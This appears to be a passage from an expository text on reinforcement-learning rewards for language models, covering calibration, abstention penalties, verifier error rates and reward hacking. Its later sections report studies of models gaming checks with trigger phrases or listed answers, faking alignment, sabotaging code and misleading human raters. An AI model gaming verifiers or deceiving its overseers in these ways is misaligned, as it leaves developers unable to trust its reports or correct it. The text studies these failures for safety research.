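The averages have to come from enough cases to separate a good cue from a nearly good one. A cue that is right 97 per cent of the time has about a one in five chance of making no mistakes in 50 patients. If it made none, a learner trained only on those 50 would have good reason to follow it. The cases also have to be varied. If the cue worked in training only because of how one hospital wrote its records, the learner's evidence for following it would be misleading at other hospitals.

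Repeating the same cases is another problem. If the learner sees the same 50 patients many times, each patient's name reveals the hidden facts about them. P(w | x) is then 0 or 1 for each patient, and the best policy is to give each of them the drug that cured them last time. The learner would do very well on these patients but might have learned nothing about how to treat a new one. Testing on new cases guards against this.

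The update rule also has to maximise the average reward, and one of the most widely used rules does not always do so. Bereket and Leskovec tested this by having models predict the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to what happened, which is highest on average when the model states the true probability. They simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each category with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. The models saw only individual answers, but two common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, still produced predictions that matched the rates almost exactly.

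The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to predict whether disturbing one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity, using results from a large gene-editing experiment. They measured calibration error, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen (0 is perfect). With PPO and RLOO, the error was at most 0.04 on disturbances the model had not seen in training. This is good evidence that rewards for single, chancy outcomes can teach a model how strong its evidence is, even though no single outcome contains that information.

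A third algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gave errors of 0.24 in the simulation and 0.29 in the gene experiment. In the simulation, it drove the model to the most extreme prediction available in every category. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Bereket and Leskovec traced the problem to dividing by the standard deviation. When most predictions are well above one half, the rewards are more spread out if the event does not happen than if it does, so the division reduces the penalty for overconfidence. Without the division, GRPO was about as well calibrated as the other algorithms.

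The drug case shows how much dividing by the standard deviation can matter. Suppose the learner has narrowed its choice to A and the drug named by a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time. Following the cue earns 20 more than A when the cue is right and 1,080 less when it is wrong. Whether the cue is right or wrong, the group contains only two levels of reward, and the division makes the gap between them the same size. Training therefore treats following the cue as nine gains for every loss of the same size. It teaches the learner to follow the cue, which averages −10, when A would earn 80. Jackson warned against this rule of choosing the drug most likely to be best.

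*AlphaBet* (2026) shows that the distortion can flatten a model's probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another instead of making the model overconfident, depending on how the spread of rewards differs between outcomes. The paper, which trains language models to forecast events, also leaves out the division.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose the hospital's check recorded only whether the patient was completely cured, with a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. Choosing A would always earn 0, while choosing B or C would earn one half on average, so the same training would now teach the learner to gamble on B or C instead of being careful.

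Most verified rewards for language models give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A learner with probability c of being right gets an average reward of c if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering gives a higher average reward whenever c is above 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected reward of 1/365.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this helps explain why language models state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They trace the tendency partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They expect a model fresh from this stage to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong if 20 per cent of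 the birthdays in the training text appear only once. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages this. Nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

Their argument is mostly about the tests developers use to compare models, but the same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. In both, guessing is the best policy given the learner's evidence and the scoring rule. The fault lies in a reward that gives the same score to a confident falsehood and an honest admission of ignorance, which most users would not consider equally bad.

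A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L, then answering earns c − (1 − c)L on average. This is above 0 only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, the designer therefore sets

L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. In the drug case, giving A corresponds to answering "I don't know". Compared with giving A, a cure gains 20 and a death loses 1,080, which is 54 times as much. A penalty of 54 gives the threshold of 0.982 found earlier.

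No single value of t suits every question, since a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. They also compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, using accuracy, which doesn't penalize errors. o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, but its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. In another test, four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if their answers disagreed. This reduced all four models' errors but also their accuracy, so a developer seeking the highest accuracy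 would not have used this method.

Several groups have used such penalties in training. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose the learner produces one false answer and one "I don't know" to the same question. Right-or-wrong scoring gives both 0, so the update favours neither, but the three-level reward scores the abstention higher. If the learner also produces a right answer, that answer scores higher than the abstention. As expected, abstention became more common during training on questions where the learner's attempts were all wrong, and less common where at least one was right.

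*TIAR* (2026) points out that this reward fixes the threshold at 50 per cent however hard the questions are. It proposes rewarding abstention more when fewer of the learner's attempts succeed. If p is the share of attempts that are right, the average reward is 2p − 1 for answering and 1 − 2p for abstaining. These are still equal when p is 50 per cent, so the change widens the gap between the two rewards on either side of the threshold but doesn't move the threshold.

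Fixed rewards can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) calls this "abstention collapse" and finds that the groups of responses with the most influence on abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always earns the higher reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question, based on an estimate of how likely the model was to answer correctly before this training. The evidence for simpler schemes is also fairly encouraging. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests several models and finds that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

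### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A learner that either answers or abstains shows only which side of the threshold it is on. Damani and colleagues instead have it give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which measures how far a stated probability was from the outcome.

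If the answer has a probability c of being right, the average reward is

c[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − c)q² = c² − (q − c)².

The learner does best by setting q equal to c. Suppose c is 0.7. Stating 70 per cent earns 0.49 on average, stating 100 per cent earns 0.40, and stating 50 per cent earns 0.45. An honest learner earns c² on average, which rises with c, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The training software doesn't need a measure of c. It only checks whether each answer was right, and over many answers the average reward is highest when the learner reports the strength of its own evidence.

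The RLCR reward is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a system that uses the answer only if the stated confidence reaches a threshold t. The system scores 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 if it abstains, which is the earlier penalty scheme on a different scale. Adding up these scores over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the RLCR reward, so this Brier-type reward prepares the learner for all levels of risk at once.

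Some rewards for honest probabilities combine badly with a reward for being right. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a learner with an even chance of being right would average about −0.19 by giving its best answer and honestly stating 50 per cent confidence. It could score 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty is limited, and Damani and colleagues prove that other scores with a suitable limit work too.

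The experiment compared RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong training on Qwen2.5-7B, using HotpotQA questions that require combining information from two paragraphs. One or both of these paragraphs were missing from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Ordinary training gave 63.0 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1 per cent accuracy and an error of 0.03. A model that always claimed certainty and was wrong 37 per cent of the time would also have an error of 0.37. The ordinary model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

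Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error only to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning. On six other sets of questions, the average error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on unfamiliar tasks often remains poor despite this improvement.

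*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), a later study by another group, also found large gains when it compared RLCR with an untrained model on mathematics problems. Calibration error fell from 0.115 to 0.051 on MATH-500, and from 0.665 to 0.134 on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. On the 2024 examination it fell from 0.534 to 0.224, which still leaves the model's stated confidence far from its actual accuracy.

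Training may fall short of the theory partly because the learner gets rewards only for the confidence levels it states, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. A model that almost always states 95 per cent will rarely learn that 60 per cent would have earned a higher reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that limited data, imperfect optimisation and a change in the kind of question can each spoil calibration, so developers should measure it on fresh questions.

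### Rare disasters

The averages that training depends on can take a long time to emerge. Suppose an AI agent that updates databases can skip the backup. Skipping it saves time worth 1 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying data, a loss of 10,000, so it loses 9 on average. In 500 independent trials, the chance of seeing no data loss is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent. So in most training runs of this length, the learner receives a reward of 1 every time it skips the backup and no penalty that would discourage it.

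The other 39 per cent of runs also give a wrong figure. One loss in 500 trials makes the average −19 and two make it −39, so no run of this length can average the true value of −9. The learner would need about 3,000 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one loss. Until it sees one, the policy its evidence favours may be one that better evidence would show to be disastrous.

A rater who knows the failure rate will object to the skipped backup all 500 times, including the times when nothing goes wrong, so an approval reward can teach caution from the first few examples. The rater's advantage is entirely this extra information, which might come from records of thousands of earlier updates or from knowing how the database works. A rater who lacked it and saw 500 clean runs would probably approve of the time saved.

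### Judging one decision by its result

People find it hard to keep judging a decision by its risks once they know the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician chooses to go ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions.

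Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people. Each saw only one version, so no one could remember an earlier rating and repeat it, as many of the original students had done. The gap was wider than in the original, and the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even participants who said the outcome should not count rated the decision higher when the patient lived.

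Baron and Hershey think that outcomes are sometimes relevant. A bad result may suggest that the decision-maker knew of a danger and ignored it, so they told their students everything the physician knew. Outcomes can also teach us about probabilities. For example, drawing cards from a deck reveals something about how many are red, but only if we don't already know the deck's contents. They add that this kind of learning helps only across a series of similar decisions and can't change how good a single decision was.

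This distinction explains how a verified reward can misjudge individual decisions and still teach good ones. Giving drug B on the same evidence is rewarded with 100 for one patient and −1000 for the next, which is extreme outcome bias. Over thousands of patients, the luck averages out and the average reward approaches the expected value. Averaging human ratings would have the same effect only if raters reacted to good and bad results in proportion to the stakes. If the students had given the same two ratings for good and bad results whatever the risk, an operation that killed half of its patients would still have averaged 0.40, on the favourable side of the scale.

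There is also no averaging when an AI agent draws a lesson from a single result. Some agents write notes about what worked and read them before the next task. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested whether such notes let luck in one run affect the next choice, using 256 artificial settings in which an agent chose between two tools of known reliability. The researchers scripted the previous run, setting whether it used the better or the worse tool and whether it succeeded. They then tested whether a note about that run changed which tool a fresh session of the same model would choose, beyond the effect of the result alone. An exploratory analysis found notes that carried luck into the next choice in two of the model services tested.

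## Wrong answers that pass the check

Luck in individual outcomes averages out over enough training cases, but a fault in the check may not. If a test suite always accepts a certain kind of faulty program, more training makes the learner more likely to write that kind of program.

### Two error rates

Let a be the proportion of wrong responses that a check accepts (its rate of accepted errors), and b the proportion of right responses that it refuses (its rate of rejected successes). A standard summary of the two, known as Youden's index, is

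J = 1 − a − b.

A right response earns the reward with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, so J is the average reward for right responses minus the average for wrong ones. If a check accepts 20 per cent of wrong responses and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, J is 0.7. J is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a coin toss. When J is negative, wrong responses earn more than right ones on average.

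In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out how J affects GRPO training when errors are random, meaning their chance depends only on whether the response is right. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, only the difference in reward between right and wrong responses determines the direction of learning. If J is above 0, the probability of a wrong response shrinks towards zero. If J is 0, the policy drifts, and if J is below 0, wrong responses come to dominate. Random errors that leave J positive slow learning down but don't change its end point. At a J of 0.5, the learner needs about twice as many steps as with a perfect check.

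This theory assumes that training can run indefinitely. Real runs have a fixed budget, and many include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gupta and Joshi point out that under such a penalty the end point of training itself depends on J. The two kinds of error also reduce performance by different amounts. In coding experiments, a model scored 20.8 with an error-free check. With a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the check's errors were rejections of correct answers and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones.

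### How often checks err

Gupta and Joshi gathered measured error rates from many studies. Three of them show how differently checks can fail.

| Check | Wrong responses accepted | Right responses refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that matches answers, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| A language model as judge, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on a set with artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

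Answer-matching rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers. On general-science questions they accepted only 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers, and in an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 per cent were correct. Most of these correct answers differed from the stored answer only in language, formatting or notation. Some rules do accept wrong answers, such as a checker that passed slightly wrong ones whenever the stored number was large.

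Test suites more often err by accepting wrong answers. When researchers expanded the tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9 per cent. On 28.5 per cent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an automated attack found a known-wrong patch that passed. Adding tests can introduce new errors. Of the tests that language models wrote to close such gaps, 61.9 per cent were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

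Model judges also tend to accept too many answers, and some are easy to manipulate. Short openings with no relevant content led Llama-3-70B to accept 80.6 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with 6.0 per cent for OpenAI's o1. Even a checker that works perfectly will misjudge answers if the answer key is wrong. About 11 per cent of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong, as are about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human verdicts on single steps of mathematical reasoning.

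OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part contains 731 programming tasks taken from the history of real projects. Leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one before a researcher made the final judgement, and five experienced engineers also reviewed each one separately. The researcher, working with the agents, found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent).

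Some of these tasks had tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents' route put it at 4.1 per cent. Other tasks had tests that insisted on details the prompt never mentioned, or prompts that pointed towards the wrong behaviour, so a sensible solution could fail. Even on the lower count, only 72.6 per cent of the tasks were sound. A model that passed 80.3 per cent must therefore have passed some broken ones, whether with an incomplete fix or by guessing or remembering a detail that the prompt left out. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. (Its auditors asked only whether the tests matched the task. Maintainers can still refuse code that passes sound tests.)

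### Rewards flipped at random

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested how much random error a learner can tolerate. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, on 57,000 mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching the stored answer. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the reward, so right responses earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1.

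With no reversals, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5 to 75.85 per cent. It still reached 72.02 per cent with 40 per cent of questions reversed, but training failed with half reversed. This fits the theory well, because a reversed question pushes the update in exactly the wrong direction. When 40 per cent are reversed, six questions in ten push the right way and four push the wrong way. J is the difference between these shares, which is 0.2 here and zero when half are reversed.

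Llama-3.1-8B fits the theory less well. Its score fell to 0 per cent when only 30 per cent of questions were reversed, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts slow learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to how well each could already reason. In support, they ran a second experiment that rewarded phrases typical of careful reasoning without checking answers. Qwen's score peaked at 70.21 per cent, then declined because the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of room to answer. They conclude that training mostly drew out abilities the model already had.

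If so, the high score with 40 per cent of rewards reversed is partly due to Qwen itself. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise finds that tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well a model already suits the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause, but some suspect that the model had already seen the test. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6 per cent of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for only 3.8 per cent.

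The errors in real answer keys are rarely random, and a model may make the same ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) imitates this by replacing stored answers with the wrong answer the model itself gave most often. Qwen models still generalised to new problems when almost every stored answer was wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had fitted the wrong answers. A different study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that errors of this kind steadily lowered performance, by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

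### Errors that the learner can trigger

If the check errs whenever a response has a certain feature, the learner can learn to produce that feature. It can't exploit random errors this way, because no feature of the response predicts them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an otherwise perfect check. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, so the true answer was always available for comparison. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered 20.6 per cent of the problems correctly before training, and its score afterwards depended heavily on the kind of error planted.

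| Error planted in the check | Right answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Refuses half of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Refuses right answers written in a common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing the name of a certain programming language | 0.6% |

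The model got around the rejections by changing its format. In a harsher version, the check rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model learned to do its sums in Chinese. It learned more slowly, but it still had to get the sum right to be rewarded. When the check accepts a wrong answer, the model can be rewarded without getting the sum right, which is the main reason accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones.

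The two planted words led to different results because the model behaved differently when it used each one. The polite word could go at the start of an ordinary solution without affecting the arithmetic. Once nearly every response contained it, nearly every response earned a reward of 1, and the model had no differences in reward left to learn from. Progress stopped early, but the model kept what it had learned. When the model used the name of the programming language, it also began to write what looked like a program followed by its output. The program was never run and the output was an arbitrary number, so training reinforced a habit that ruined the answers.

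Egashira and colleagues then tried about 60 short phrases as triggers, with one training run each. Two of the phrases had similarly poor associations with right answers at the start. One appeared in 12.8 per cent of the untrained model's responses, and after training on it the model repeated the prompt and got 2 per cent of its sums right. The other appeared in 5.9 per cent of responses and faded during training, and the trained model scored 89 per cent. A bad habit has to be common enough at the start for the rewards to strengthen it before the rewards for right answers eliminate it.

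Measuring J before training can therefore mislead. Suppose that a check accepts every right response, and that 5 per cent of wrong responses contain the trigger. J is then 0.95, higher than for any check in the earlier table. If training leads the learner to include the trigger every time, the check accepts every wrong response and J falls to 0, even though the check is unchanged, because J also depends on the responses the check receives. Egashira and colleagues also found that reducing an error can make the result worse. Models trained with a check that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer did worse than those trained with a check that accepted them on both sides.

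Errors in real checks have followed both patterns. Gupta and Joshi report a run with a model judge in which 94 per cent of outputs turned into the same stock opening. In another run they report, leaky programming tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The errors those tests accepted did not spread over 800 steps, so a model does not always learn to repeat the errors a check lets through.

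### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A check can also work as written and still reward the wrong thing. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a general rule for the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The check applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels. A response that lists the eastbound trains by name will pass, although it contains no general rule.

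To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues gave every train and car a new name and ran the same response again. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which learned from verifiable rewards, used the shortcut. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the researchers class as models without such training, never did. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels of puzzles and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini used none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some responses listed the trains openly, while others wrote the list in the form of a rule, which at first looked like a proper answer.

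The commercial models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so comparing them can't establish the cause. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, one with the original check and one with the check that renames the trains. With the original check, a gap opened between the training reward and the score under renaming. According to Gupta and Joshi, it appeared at about step 250 and reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

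The original check was accurate, but only about a fact that the designers did not ultimately care about, as with a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem. In ordinary mathematics, an answer check also falls short if the designers want sound reasoning as well as right answers. *Cliff* (2026), which trains a model on a teacher model's verdicts about its reasoning, reports that the teacher and the answer check agreed on 85 to 90 per cent of responses. In many of the disagreements, the answer was right but the teacher judged the reasoning faulty, though the teacher may have been wrong about some of them.

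### When reward rises and correctness falls

A wrong response that passes the check doesn't necessarily reduce the number of right ones, because it may replace another wrong response. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training reduces correctness. They assume that the check accepts every right response and some wrong ones. If the check accepts a response with probability p, and a share q of accepted responses are wrong, then the probability of a right response is p(1 − q).

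Suppose that training has the following effect.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted responses (p) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Share of those that are wrong (q) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Right responses, p(1 − q) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Accepted errors, pq | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The developers see the average reward climb from 0.5 to 0.7 while the model gets worse at the task. This is reward hacking. Moya and colleagues prove that it occurs along a training run exactly when, at some moment,

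p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as the check accepts more responses overall. In the example, with p and 1 − q averaged over the whole change, the loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the gain is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so correctness falls by 0.10. Correctness can rise even as the share of errors grows. If q had risen only to 0.35, the share of correct responses would have increased slightly to 0.455, even though the share of errors among accepted responses had more than tripled.

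Two forces determine whether q grows. The first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is that accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so training strengthens them more as they become more common. The second is leakage, which occurs when a change that makes right responses more likely relative to rejected ones also makes accepted errors more likely. For instance, learning to end with an answer in the expected form might help a learner that copies more than it helps one that calculates. Leakage can also be negative, in which case the change makes accepted errors less likely.

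Their formula gives a leakage of −1 and a hack bias of 2q for a learner with only three adjustable scores, one each for right responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. The share of errors among accepted responses, q, therefore grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below. A language model's responses share millions of parameters, so errors can start to gain at a lower share. In a simulation that began with q at 0.1, reward and correctness both improved. When q began at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and when it began at 0.5, correctness fell throughout.

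### Why the training record cannot settle it

Developers keep detailed records of training, but Moya and colleagues prove that no one can identify accepted errors from these records alone, even if the records include every prompt, response, reward and parameter.

The check gives the same rewards whether all the responses it accepts are right or some of them are wrong. The learner therefore receives the same updates and goes on to produce the same responses in both cases, so the training records are statistically identical. Any alarm based on the record must go off as often when all the accepted responses are right, and the alarm is false, as when some are wrong.

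Knowing that some responses are wrong doesn't reveal which ones, because different assignments of right and wrong would leave the same record. No automatic adjustment based only on that record can be guaranteed to reduce wrong responses without also reducing right ones, since a response that is wrong under one assignment is right under another.

The theorem is easy to overstate. Someone who reads the train puzzles and sees a list of names where a rule should be will recognise the shortcut at once, because they know what the task was for as well as what is in the record. That knowledge is the extra information the theorem requires. A program can use an assumption instead. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a slight change in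 the response greatly changes its reward, so they penalise the learner for moving onto such peaks. In one run on school mathematics with a model as judge, the true score collapsed under ordinary training but not with the penalty.

The penalty can fail when the assumption is false. Ackermann and colleagues say they have not shown that the penalty keeps a learner away from errors that earn a steady reward over a wide area. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, accepted errors increased despite a penalty of this type.

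### What audits add

An audit establishes whether an accepted response is right. An adjustment that makes the errors it finds less likely may also make right responses less likely, if they share features with those errors. Moya and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the adjustment that leaves the growth in acceptance unchanged. Every accepted response is either right or an error, so any probability that the errors lose goes to right responses.

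They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, with a task of replacing digits according to rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong earlier, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples of which 30 per cent were right and 30 per cent were wrong but passed the check. After ordinary training with GRPO, 99.4 per cent of the model's responses passed the check, but only 2.2 per cent were right. With audits of every accepted response, 97.2 per cent were right, and with audits of a random quarter of them, 95.2 per cent were.

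The quarter did nearly as well as the whole partly because the errors were similar. Making a model less likely to copy one hint also makes it less likely to copy the others. The audits were also always correct, and the formal guarantee assumes that they cover all the accepted errors the learner produces. A learner with many unrelated shortcuts would be harder to correct from a sample.

### Effects on wider conduct

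In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether the damage from cheating spreads beyond the task. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's own training process where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code, including the study's own code, although no reward had encouraged any of this. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts produced good behaviour in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model worked as an agent.

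One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to wider misbehaviour. Rewarding much the same responses had very different effects depending on whether the model had been told that cheating was acceptable. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for doing what it has reason to regard as forbidden becomes more disposed to do forbidden things in general. The researchers gave the model information about how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so the study is better evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour than of how often it does.

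Training may also change whose standard a model tries to meet. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one kind of behaviour and its users or developers another. Later versions sided with the grader more. A model could acquire this tendency to seek reward as such without ever having exploited a fault in a check.

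### Are better checks and audits enough?

One reply is that developers only need to find and repair the faults, and some repairs do work very well. The renaming check removed the incentive to list trains. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for weaknesses before training starts by running the check on many altered responses to see which ones it wrongly accepts. Repairs can also take little work. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers used just 16 sample responses per task to predict which leaky tests would reward wrong code, and fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem. In another study, tighter security around the graders of AI agents cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without reducing success on the tasks.

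These repairs address known faults. One team retrained a model judge on the tricks that had fooled it. The average number of accepted errors per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the earlier collapses recurred. But a fresh search found new tricks, which got between 8.75 and 31 per cent of wrong answers past the improved judges. Egashira and colleagues instead substituted a perfect check at every tenth step, which largely rescued the runs that had stalled but not the run that had collapsed. That run needed the perfect check at every second step. Even then, the learner usually kept producing the trigger alongside its right answers.

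Random audits find common errors quickly. If one accepted response in ten is wrong, 29 audits have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. If one in a hundred is wrong, it takes about 300 audits to have the same chance. This supports an optimistic view, because an error has to become common before it lowers correctness much, and by then a modest number of audits should catch it. Audits are less reassuring where a single error could do great harm.

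The harder problem is who conducts the audit. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, a program could compute the true answer, but developers could have used that program as the original check. Where no such program exists, or it takes too many resources to run often, the auditor is likely to be a person or another model reading the response. The audit then depends on what that auditor can see and understand, and the auditor might accept a list of trains written in the form of a rule. Audits can make a verified reward track the intended standard more closely, but on such tasks they do so by reintroducing an evidence-relative judgement.

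Even perfect checks would not eliminate reward-seeking. A learner disposed to give right answers and a learner disposed to give whatever the grader rewards would produce the same responses and earn the same rewards, so training would not favour either. Their responses would differ only later, on a task where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

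## Wrong answers that win approval

Approval can rise while a learner gets no better at its task. Suppose that half of a learner's answers are right, and that raters accept 80 per cent of the right ones and 41 per cent of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 60.5 per cent. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters accept 65 per cent of them, approval rises to 72.5 per cent with no gain in accuracy. Approval also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right, as the share of approved answers that are right falls from 66 to 55 per cent. Youden's index for the raters, which here is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, falls from 0.39 to 0.15.

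### Three minutes to judge an answer

The figures of 41 and 65 per cent come from a real experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The experiment distinguished three rewards. The oracle reward is what developers want, in this case correctness. The human reward is the verdict of one person working under a time limit. The training reward is a cheap automatic stand-in for that verdict. The researchers expected that if a model learned to exploit weaknesses in the stand-in, it would also mislead people who shared those weaknesses.

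The experiments used two tasks. In the reading task, from the QuALITY collection, the learner had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argue for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS collection, it had to write a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the collection's tests for that problem, 34 on average. The learners were small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming.

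For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One predicted people's verdicts on answers to such questions, and the other predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. For the programming task, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters mostly ran a couple of simple tests, so the team set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

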